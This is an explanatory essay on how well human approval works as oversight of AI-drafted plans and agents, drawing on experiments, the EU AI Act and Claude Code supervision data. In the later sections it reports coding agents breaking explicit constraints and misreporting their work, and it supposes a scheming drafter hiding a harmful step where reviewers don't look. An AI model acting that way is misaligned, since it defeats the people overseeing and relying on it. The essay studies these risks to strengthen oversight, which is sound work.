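When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed its choice of ingredient 64% of the time and picked the right ingredient 8% of the time. With a forcing function, people followed the AI's choice 48% of the time and picked the right ingredient 27% of the time. People without AI picked the right ingredient 49% of the time on the same meals, so the forcing functions undid a bit less than half of the harm. Across all meals, people with AI did about equally well with and without forcing functions, and better than people without AI.

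Of these designs, choosing before seeing the AI's suggestion is the closest to drafting one's own plan before consulting an AI. The experiment did not show that it worked better than a 30-second wait.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that people disliked the versions that worked best. Their evidence is a correlation in which people who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. On average, people found the forcing functions more complex than the other designs but were almost as willing to use them often (3.62 against 3.78 out of 5, a difference that could be due to chance). An office that adds a pause to its approval form should expect some complaints, but this experiment doesn't show that people would refuse to use the form.

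The benefit was also uneven. Forcing functions raised the share of fully correct answers on the misleading questions from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy demanding thinking. Among people who enjoy it less, the share rose from 3% to 6%, an increase that could be due to chance.

Another kind of forcing function holds back part of the AI's reasoning. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, tested this with 264 people solving shortest-path puzzles and 210 people correcting short texts. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions, presumably because people had to work out the rest for themselves.

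### Questions about an AI's plan

Unlike a shortest-path problem, which has a right answer, a plan can be wrong in ways that nobody has listed beforehand. Ghosh and colleagues tested forcing functions on AI-written plans with 214 people in the UK and the US. Each person reviewed an AI's work on five writing tasks, each with a plan of four or six steps and a draft that followed it. The researchers had produced the plans and drafts in advance with GPT-4o, and three of the plans contained a planted error.

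| Task | Error in the plan |
|---|---|
| Announce three improvements at a library | None |
| Report on user reviews of an app | A wrong step |
| Write a persuasive essay | None |
| Reorganise the minutes of a council meeting | A missing step |
| Summarise a news article | Irrelevant extra steps |

In the app task, the wrong step was to "emphasize commonly cited positives". The resulting draft described a well-loved product, although many reviews complained about vanishing reminders and unreliable syncing.

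After reading the plan and draft, people rated how ready both were to use. Then 45 of them answered a question about the plan's assumptions, 50 answered a "what if" question, 59 answered both, and 60 just clicked a button to proceed. Everyone rated the work again and wrote feedback on it, with a possible bonus for good feedback. The researchers counted the feedback as accurate if it identified the planted error or correctly said there was none.

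For example, one step of the plan for the library notice was to list the improvements clearly and concisely. The assumptions prompt was a question about what lay behind that step, with two suggested answers: that brevity helps readers see the value of each improvement, or that technical detail makes a notice more trustworthy. People could also type their own answer, and they had to examine at least one step before going on.

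In the what-if prompt, people answered "Which is the most critical step in the plan?" and then "What happens if this step fails or changes?" They typed a few words, and "No impact" was an acceptable answer.

The table gives the results after correction for the number of comparisons. Underreliance here means finding fault with a plan that had none.

| Measure | Differences between the prompts | Compared with no prompt |
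|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of feedback | Assumptions better than what-if | No significant difference |
| Overreliance | Assumptions lower than what-if | No significant difference |
| Underreliance | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Overall workload | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Mental demand of the questions | Assumptions lower than both together | Not applicable |
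| Helpfulness, as people rated it | Both together higher than either alone | Not applicable |

Ghosh and colleagues found that people who answered the assumptions question accepted fewer flawed plans than people who answered the what-if question. The effect size implies a gap of at most about 19 percentage points. The control group fell in between and did not differ significantly from either. These results support a narrower claim than the abstract's statement that the assumptions prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance".

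So the assumptions prompt may have helped slightly, while the what-if prompt did some harm. Asking what would happen if a step failed invites people to explain why the step matters, which could make a bad step look more valuable. This explanation is a guess that the experiment didn't test.

The helpfulness ratings also differ from the abstract, which states that people found the what-if prompt more helpful, because the difference between the two single prompts was not significant. People rated the combination most helpful, but it did not significantly improve what they caught. An organisation that chose its review questions by asking staff which ones they liked could easily pick questions that don't improve what staff catch.

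### An appendix that points the other way

The published statistics also imply that the tests of accuracy and overreliance treated every answer as independent, although each person gave several. This can make a difference look more certain than it is, because one person who accepts everything counts as several pieces of evidence. A mixed-effects model avoids this problem by allowing for differences between people, and Ghosh and colleagues report one in an appendix.

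That model appears to contradict their main finding. Adjusted for the tasks and for people's traits, accuracy was 33% with the assumptions prompt, 42% with both prompts, 52% with no prompt and 58% with the what-if prompt. By these estimates, people who got the assumptions prompt alone did significantly worse than people who got no prompt.

The most likely explanation is that the model was predicting wrong answers and the researchers labelled its results as predictions of right ones. The model's ranking of the four groups is the exact reverse of the ranking by simple averages. As labelled, its results also show people doing better on the plans with errors, although they did worse in the raw data, and show open-minded thinkers as less accurate. One sentence in the appendix describes the assumptions prompt as making incorrect judgments less likely.

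If the labels are reversed, the adjusted accuracy becomes 67% with the assumptions prompt and 48% with no prompt, which would be a success. But the appendix defines the outcome as correct answers and never mentions reversed coding. Oddly, it also reports that the corrected comparison between the assumptions prompt and no prompt is far from significant (p = 0.33), while a smaller gap between the assumptions prompt and the combination comes close (p = 0.06). Only a reanalysis of the data could settle this. Until then, the assumptions prompt is promising but may not beat an ordinary review.

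### Would the questions have found the missing test?

Ghosh and colleagues also interviewed 12 people while they worked with the prompts. Five had gone to the draft first and paid less attention to the plan. Both kinds of question led people back to steps and source documents they had skipped, so a prompt might help just by getting people to read the plan. One participant, when asked about assumptions, noticed that the AI had assumed information that wasn't in the source.

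When questions are tied to the steps of a plan, no question covers a missing step. To notice that the test period was missing, the manager would have had to look at the transfer step and realise that it assumed the records would arrive intact. In the experiment, GPT-4o also wrote the suggested assumptions, and a model that omits a test period may not suggest the assumption that would reveal the gap either.

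For the manager's plan, the what-if question looks more promising. Asking "What happens if the transfer fails?" leads almost directly to the problem that the old contract will have ended. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that questions about assumptions may suit writing tasks, where the main risk is a poor framing, and that what-if questions may be more useful for checking how robust a procedure is. Their ranking of the two prompts therefore shouldn't decide which one a project team uses.

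### Changing how much the AI writes

The other approach is to have the person write more of the first version. For *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), Dhillon, Molaei and colleagues tested two levels of help from GPT-3, a now outdated model, in 2023. Each of the 131 participants wrote three short argumentative texts: one alone, one with suggestions for the next sentence, and one with suggestions for the next paragraph.

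Compared with writing alone, ownership fell by 3.66 points on a 20-point scale when the AI suggested sentences and by 5.65 when it suggested paragraphs. Quality, on a seven-point scale, fell by 0.29 points with sentence suggestions and rose by 0.18 with paragraph suggestions. People who didn't write regularly gained the most from paragraph suggestions, while professional writers showed no clear gain. A current model would probably improve the texts much more, which would make the larger suggestions harder to resist. Dhillon and colleagues counted spelling mistakes in the finished texts but did not measure whether people caught errors in the AI's suggestions.

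An AI could also supply an outline and leave the writing to the person. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, had 47 people do two tasks about a short story. In the analytical task, the AI's help was a complete answer, and people who saw it wrote texts closer to it in wording, structure and sentiment than people who didn't. In the creative task, the help was a set of bullet points, and the only clear effect was on sentiment. Because the kind of help changed along with the task, either could explain the difference. Welzel and Vincent did not measure ownership or whether people caught errors.

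An outline would protect a planner less than an essayist, because an ordered list of steps is already most of a plan, while an essayist with an outline still has most of the essay to write.

### Comments in the margin

With comment-only assistance, the AI comments on parts of a text and the person decides what to do about them. *AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025) introduces a tool of this kind for Microsoft Word and compares it with an ordinary chat window. Twenty-two students used both to revise mediocre essays from college admissions tests, with eight minutes per essay.

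When fixing grammar and style, students using the chat window pasted an average of 199 words at a time and changed 22.5% of the document, compared with 35 words and 6.8% when they used comments. One student said of the chat window, "I kind of just copy-pasted the whole revised essay." When improving the essay's structure, students again pasted less with comments, but the share of the document they changed didn't differ significantly.

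Students felt much more like the main contributor to the revision with comments than with chat (4.0 versus 2.3 out of 5), and more in control (4.1 versus 3.5). But they found the work with comments more mentally demanding (81 versus 52 out of 100), although it took about the same time. Lou and colleagues consider the extra effort useful because it came from deciding about each change.

The experiment does not show whether the extra effort produced better checking. The article calls the revisions comparable in quality, but its only evidence is that students rated their own performance about the same. The researchers also did not test whether students rejected bad comments. Because the students revised other people's essays, the experiment shows how comments affect ownership of a revision, not of a plan that someone wrote and then had an AI criticise.

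### Writing the first draft oneself

When the person drafts first and the AI revises, the person has to think about the problem before seeing any solution, which gives them a standard for judging the AI's changes. The best evidence that this helps with checking comes from the experiment that had people choose an ingredient before seeing the AI's choice, but it could not separate the effect of choosing first from the effect of waiting. Evidence about motivation is also mixed. The goal-setting chatbots that commented on people's own goals improved the goals but left people somewhat less determined to act.

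If the AI returns its revisions to a plan as a clean new version, the person again has a finished AI text to check and could miss a deletion, such as the removal of a test period. Marked changes or comments avoid this because the person can see each proposed change and has to decide whether to accept it.

None of these experiments measured both ownership and the detection of errors:

| Procedure | Experiment | Ownership | Detection of the AI's errors |
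|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the AI's plan | Ghosh and colleagues | Not reported | Measured, with no clear gain over no prompt |
| AI suggests sentences or paragraphs | Dhillon and colleagues | Measured, lower with both and lowest with paragraphs | Not measured |
| AI gives an outline or a full answer | Welzel and Vincent | Not measured | Not measured |
| AI comments in the margin | Lou and colleagues | Measured, higher than with chat | Not measured |
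| Person decides first, then sees the AI's choice | Buçinca and colleagues | Not measured | Measured, better with forcing functions as a group |

They therefore can't show whether a procedure that makes people feel a plan is theirs also makes them better at finding the plan's faults. To find out, researchers could give the same planning task to people working under each procedure, plant the same errors in the AI's drafts and comments, and ask about ownership before revealing the errors.

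### One quarterly plan under three procedures

Suppose the manager now has to plan the next quarter, when the team must move its help pages to new software, train two recruits and deal with a price change in week ten. The AI's draft puts the busiest part of the move in week ten too. Everyone on the team knows that customers' calls double after a price change, but nobody told the AI. The times and costs below are invented for illustration.

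| Procedure | What the manager does | Time | What it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval only | Reads the AI's plan and accepts it | 15 minutes | The manager's time |
| Prompted review | Reads the plan, writes down what each main step assumes, and asks what happens if it fails | 40 minutes | Attention to the plan's weak points |
| Human first draft | Drafts the plan, asks the AI for comments and decides on each one | 2 hours | Ownership, and knowledge of why the plan looks as it does |

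If the manager only had to approve the plan, they would probably notice a misspelled name or a date after the end of the quarter. They might not notice that the two tasks in week ten need the same people, because each task looks reasonable and the plan doesn't show the conflict.

Under prompted review, the manager has to write down the assumption behind the move in week ten, which is that somebody will be free to do it. Writing that down could well remind them of the price change. But a manager in a hurry can write "assumes staff are available" and go on to the next step. The procedure gives the manager an opportunity to think but can't guarantee that they take it, and it does little to make the plan feel like theirs.

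If the manager wrote the first draft, they would probably start with the price change, because they dread that week, and fit everything else around it. As a result, they would remember why the move has to finish by week eight, which would help if the software arrived late. They might make other mistakes, such as allowing too little time for training because the last recruits learned quickly. People tend to be lenient about such mistakes in their own plans, so the AI's comments matter here, and the manager has to be willing to accept the good ones.

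Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how much work a fault causes. Suppose a clash like the one in week ten would cause 40 hours of extra work for the team. Prompted review takes 25 minutes longer than approval, so it makes up that time if it prevents one such fault in every 96 plans. A human first draft takes 105 minutes longer than approval and has to prevent one in about 23. If a fault causes only three hours of extra work, prompted review has to prevent one in every seven plans, and a human first draft has to prevent a fault in more than half of them. This arithmetic leaves out the value of a more committed manager and the harm from a reviewer who mistakenly changes a sound plan.

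By this reasoning, a human first draft makes sense for a plan that will occupy a team for three months but not for next Tuesday's agenda. As a compromise, the manager could spend ten minutes listing what the quarter has to accommodate before opening the AI's draft. The list would almost certainly include the price change in week ten, and the manager could then check the draft against something the AI didn't write.

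## What human approval of an AI-drafted plan is worth as oversight

Oversight is meaningful when a human reviewer can find a bad plan and stop or change it. A formal sign-off only records that somebody agreed. Even a careful manager can end up giving only a sign-off if they lack the knowledge to judge the plan or the power to act on that judgment.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They argue that a person oversees an AI system effectively only if they meet four conditions:

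- **Causal power:** the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button, or an objection that nobody will consider, is only a "pseudo-option".
- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know what would reduce it.
- **Self-control:** the person can choose any available action and follow through. Someone whose monitoring job is so dull that their mind can't help wandering lacks it.
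- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to reduce the risks, while giving due weight to other people's interests.

All four are matters of degree, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each is enough.

The manager who approved the twelve-week plan had causal power, since they could have rejected it or added a test. That power is weaker in practice if the plan is due at five o'clock and no other plan exists. Sterz and colleagues would still count rejection as a real but unattractive option. But people with no meaningful choice may feel like bystanders. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing drones, participants without such a choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their own actions and a crash.

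The main risk of AI drafting is to epistemic access, meaning the approver's understanding of the plan, because someone who only reads a plan may not work out what it requires. Sterz and colleagues also warn that people who see a system's output first tend to notice information that agrees with it.

Reviewing one plan hardly threatens a reviewer's self-control, but reviewing fifty a week could. AI drafting has a mixed effect on the reviewer's intentions. People who feel less ownership of a text may also feel less responsible for it, but people who write a plan themselves have reasons to defend it even if it is bad. Sterz and colleagues describe a role conflict that arises when the person overseeing an AI also uses it for their own goals. A manager who badly wants the schedule finished has that conflict whether a person or an AI wrote the draft.

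Losing ownership weakens oversight only if reviewers also care less about finding faults or know less, because ownership is not itself one of the four conditions.

### What European law says about automation bias

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 turns some of these conditions into legal duties. Its *Article 14* requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. Under paragraph 4(b), they must also be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on that output, which the Act calls automation bias.

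These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as education and asylum, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. It will apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

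These rules probably won't cover most AI-drafted plans. The European Commission has estimated that only 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025). A chatbot that helps a manager change software suppliers would not normally count as high-risk.

Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that the rule on automation bias will achieve much where it does apply. The Act places the duty on the company that provides the system, but the customer controls many causes of the bias, including workload and training. Providers may decide that a warning notice is enough. The rule will also be hard to enforce, because a single decision rarely proves that someone relied too much on a machine, and people may disagree about what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore want courts and standards bodies to read Article 14 as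 requiring measures that actually reduce the bias. They add that such measures could overcorrect and lead people to reject good output.

Some evidence suggests that awareness of risks alone doesn't make people careful. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 software developers who use AI coding agents. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices were more likely than others to approve agents' actions without close review. Knowing about incidents probably doesn't cause carelessness, because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and have more actions to approve.

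### Oversight as an excuse

Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that a rule requiring human review can make things worse. Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world and found that they rarely cited evidence that people could do the oversight they called for. Most of the research suggested that people could not, because they accept wrong output and override correct output. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were.

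Green also objects that ineffective oversight makes a bad system look acceptable. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a court allowed judges to consult a risk score when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score is useful only if it can change sentences, which brings back the errors and biases that worried the court.

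Oversight rules also move blame towards the people with the least power. After a false facial recognition match led to a wrongful arrest in Detroit, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators. The department's leaders had chosen to use the system, and the chief himself had said it was wrong 96% of the time.

A company that would never let an AI plan a change of suppliers on its own may allow it if a manager has to approve the plan. If the manager can't find the plan's faults, that approval could give the company false confidence in the plan, and the manager could be blamed if it fails.

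*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, calls human review "incoherent" for many tasks that general-purpose AI performs. A person using a narrow tool still does the analysis and can judge whether the tool's output makes sense. A general-purpose AI does the analysis for them, and checking that analysis properly takes the time and expertise that the AI was supposed to save.

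That is a serious problem for faults such as a missing step, which a reviewer can find only by redoing some of the planning. But "incoherent" is still too strong, because many other faults are much easier to find than to avoid. Looking up a reference takes a minute, and a prompted review of a plan can take far less time than writing one. An organisation can accept saving less time than it hoped in exchange for better checking.

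Sterz and colleagues accept that people often oversee AI badly but warn against dismissing oversight as a whole, because people have caught machines' errors in some settings. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for review by people who lack the practical means to judge independently. As a remedy, it proposes testing whether reviewers have enough time, expertise, evidence and authority.

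Green partly agrees with these replies, conceding that better design could improve oversight. Green would let a government agency use an algorithm with human review if the agency first published evidence that the review works and won public approval. The remaining disagreement is mostly about the burden of proof. Green would not allow the system to be used until the evidence exists, which seems right for prison sentences but excessive for most office plans.

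### How many flawed plans get through

A simple model helps show when weaker checking matters. Let p be the chance that a draft contains a serious flaw, and d the chance that review finds the flaw if there is one. Assume that people repair every flaw they find. The share of plans that an organisation adopts with a serious flaw is then:

share adopted with a flaw = p × (1 − d)

Suppose people make serious mistakes in 30% of their own plans, and review finds 40% of those mistakes. Suppose an AI makes serious mistakes in 10% of its drafts, but review finds only 20% of them. These numbers are invented, and the lower detection rate for AI drafts is an assumption, since researchers have rarely compared the two rates directly.

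| For every 100 plans | Drafts with a serious flaw | Flaws that review finds | Plans adopted with a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-authored (p = 0.30, d = 0.40) | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| AI-drafted (p = 0.10, d = 0.20) | 10 | 2 | 8 |

Reviewers catch flaws in the AI's drafts at half the rate they do in human drafts, yet the organisation adopts fewer than half as many flawed plans when the AI drafts them. Even if nobody read the AI's drafts, it would adopt 10 flawed plans, compared with 18 from human drafts. With these detection rates, the organisation adopts fewer flawed plans by using the AI as long as the AI's flaw rate is below 22.5%, three-quarters of the human rate.

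In the model, the value of approval is the rate at which review prevents flawed plans, p × d. This is 12 in every 100 for self-authored plans and two in every 100 for AI drafts. Most of the safety in the second case comes from the quality of the drafts, so a company that credits its approval process for the good results is mistaken.

Catching two flawed plans may not justify the review, because reviewers can also damage sound ones, as people did when they edited an AI's correct plan for setting alarms. In the example, 90 of every 100 AI drafts are sound. If reviewers introduce flaws into 3% of those, they damage 2.7 plans while fixing two. The review is then worthwhile only if the flaws it catches would have done more harm than the ones it introduces.

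### What reverses the result

AI makes plans easier to draft, so an organisation may produce more of them. If it adopts 300 AI-drafted plans with a flaw rate of 8%, where it used to adopt 100 self-authored plans with a flaw rate of 18%, it will have 24 flawed plans instead of 18. It may still be better off if the additional 200 plans cover work that people used to do without a plan.

Extra volume can also lower the detection rate, d. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), a critique of Google DeepMind's argument that one of its systems was safe, warns that review capacity is unlikely to grow as fast as AI output and that people check less as they come to trust a system. If detection falls from 20% to 5% because the same reviewers now read three times as many plans, the number of undetected flawed plans among the 300 rises from 24 to 28.5. In this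 example, the extra plans add many more undetected flaws than the drop in detection does.

The model also gives every serious flaw the same weight. If the flaws that survive in AI drafts do more than 2.25 times as much harm on average as those that survive in people's own plans, the eight in AI drafts do more harm in total than the 18 in people's own. This could happen if reviewers catch the AI's obvious mistakes and miss the ones that take expert knowledge to see. Many organisations may also use the same AI model, which could leave the same test out of ten managers' plans, whereas ten managers planning alone will probably make different mistakes.

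The most troubling case is a drafter whose aims differ from the reviewer's. Honest mistakes occur in many places, including where reviewers look. A drafter trying to get a particular step approved would put it where nobody checks, or give it a convincing reason. Suppose two in every 100 AI plans contain such a step and reviewers never catch it. The number of flawed plans rises only from eight to 10. But if each of those two does more than five times the harm of an ordinary flaw, the AI's plans become the more harmful ones overall, and a low average flaw rate would not reveal this.

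A plan can depart from the user's interests even if the AI that drafted it isn't scheming. A software supplier could offer a planning tool that always recommends buying more of its software. More often, an AI loses track of what its user wants. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions with coding agents and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 38% of these episodes, the agent had broken an explicit constraint, in 27% it had misread what the developer wanted, and in 23% it had misreported its own work, for instance by declaring success too early. Episodes could belong to more than one category. These figures aren't evidence of hidden goals, but an inaccurate report makes a flaw harder to find whether or not it was meant to deceive. The study also counted only problems that developers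 noticed and complained about, so its figures leave out any that went unnoticed.

### Plans for people and plans for agents

When people carry out a plan, its results also depend on whether they follow through. In the example, 82 of 100 self-authored plans and 92 of 100 AI-drafted ones are free of serious flaws. If people complete 90% of their own sound plans but only 75% of the AI's, they finish about 74 of their own and 69 of the AI's, so the AI's drafts produce worse results even though more of them are sound.

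At these flaw rates, the AI's advantage disappears if people complete its plans less than about 89% as often as their own. In the goals experiment, people given AI-written goals acted on 73% as many goals as people who wrote their own. The gap is probably smaller at work, where other people expect progress.

People who carry out a plan also provide a late check on it, as the manager's team did when they noticed the missing test in week seven.

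An AI agent doesn't need anyone's enthusiasm to carry out a plan. Given the same twelve-week plan and access to the customer records, it might complete the transfer overnight, so no one would have the chance to notice the problem in week seven. The manager has to be willing to watch the agent and know enough to recognise when to stop it.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that nobody can approve every action of an agent that works through a long task. It distinguishes people "in the loop", who approve every decision, from people "on the loop", who monitor and step in, and people "over the loop", who set objectives and review overall results. Monitoring is more practical than approving every action, but it requires some way to tell a bad action from an unusual one. A plan could provide part of this, because a person who knows it well can see when the agent departs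 from it, though it can't help if the agent is following a bad plan.

### How often people approve and interrupt agents

Software developers already supervise agents every day, and companies have begun to publish data on this supervision. Most of the figures below come from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), both published by Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code.

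| What users of Claude Code did | How often |
|---|---|
| Approved a request to take a single action | 97% of requests |
| Rejected a plan that the agent presented for approval | 39% of plans |
| Let the agent run without any manual approval, as new users | About 20% of sessions |
| Let the agent run without any manual approval, after about 750 sessions | Over 40% of sessions |
| Interrupted the agent, as new users | 5% of turns |
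| Interrupted the agent, as more experienced users | About 9% of turns |

As the first two rows show, users approve almost every request for a single action but send back about two plans in five, so they evidently don't treat plan review as a formality. However, a rejection doesn't necessarily mean the user found a flaw. Users may reject a plan because they changed their minds or explained themselves badly, and Anthropic doesn't report whether the rejected plans were worse than the approved ones.

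A 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness either, since most of the requests were probably harmless. To measure how often people catch dangerous requests, researchers have to know which requests are dangerous. Anthropic commissioned a test of this kind with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work in an artificial environment without knowing what the study was measuring. At one point in each session, the text of a permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

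These testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, so real users may do better. The decline within sessions is harder to dismiss, and Sterz and colleagues would expect it when a task wears down a person's self-control.

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of developers who closely reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. They may have considered those actions safe. But an action such as deleting data or reading a password file can do harm without leaving any trace in the code they review.

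Experienced users of Claude Code approve individual steps less often and interrupt more often. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step to active monitoring, which is plausible, but experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, in which more goes wrong. Also, only some interruptions are corrections. Users supplied missing technical context or corrected something in 32% of interruptions, while in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

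Knowledge of the subject seems to help when something goes wrong. In Anthropic's study of about 400,000 coding sessions, a classifier rated how well each user understood the task. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of those with expert users ended in success confirmed by evidence such as passing tests, compared with 4% of those with novices. The comparison accounts for the type and value of the work, but experts may differ from novices in other ways. The result fits the view that supervisors need to understand the work as well as be able to stop it.

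### Whether anyone still needs to own the plan

Perhaps none of this requires the person responsible for a plan to feel that it is theirs. Better drafts could make careful review less necessary, and an independent reviewer or another AI could do whatever review is still needed.

The model supports the argument from better drafts. If the AI's flaw rate fell from 10% to 5%, four flawed plans in every 100 would get through the same weak review. To get the same result from review alone, an organisation would have to raise detection from 20% to 60%, which looks much harder.

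An organisation cannot easily tell how good the AI's drafts are, because it sees only the flaws that its reviewers find, at least until something goes wrong. If reviewers find flaws in two of 100 plans, it could be that 10 drafts were flawed and they caught a fifth of them, or that 40 were flawed and they caught one in 20. In the second case, the organisation has adopted 38 flawed plans. Weak review therefore makes an AI look better than it is. To tell the two cases apart, the organisation would have to plant flaws in some drafts, or follow a sample of approved plans to see how they turn out.

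Independent reviewers don't need to feel ownership of a plan to scrutinise it, as the journalists who exposed South Africa's draft AI policy showed. Article 14 requires two people to confirm certain biometric identifications separately. But adding a second reviewer who is only as good as the first reduces the number of flawed AI plans only from eight in 100 to 6.4, even if the two notice flaws independently. If both notice the same flaws, the number doesn't fall at all. A second reviewer is more useful when they know something the first doesn't, such as how data transfers usually fail. Independent reviewers also leave once the review is over, so somebody else has to understand the plan in week seven.

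The best evidence for AI critics comes from the test with dangerous commands. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%), while testers refused 143. Testers refused only six of the commands that auto mode missed, so adding a human would have raised the total to 943, an improvement of about half a percentage point. Those six were 5% of the commands auto mode missed, whereas testers refused 15% of the rest. People and the AI critic seem to find the same commands hard to judge, which makes people a poor backup.

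Anthropic was testing its own product and wanted to make it the default. Even allowing for that, the gap is so large that individual permission requests would be hard to defend as the main safeguard against commands like these. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

The automated check looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems, and these are often recognisable from a command's text. An AI critic reviewing a plan has a different task, because a plan can be wrong for the organisation even if every step is harmless. A critic built on the same model as the drafter may miss the same problems. If AI systems help build the monitors that oversee them, those monitors are no longer an independent safeguard, according to the critique of DeepMind's safety case.

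A good AI critic might well have told the manager that the twelve-week plan had no test period, since it is common knowledge that data transfers need testing. But it would have needed the end date of the old contract to say that the test had to happen before week seven. Somebody has to know the business well enough to supply such facts and to notice when a plan ignores them. That person doesn't have to feel that the plan is theirs, but people usually gain this knowledge by working on plans, and they will get less practice if an AI writes every first draft.
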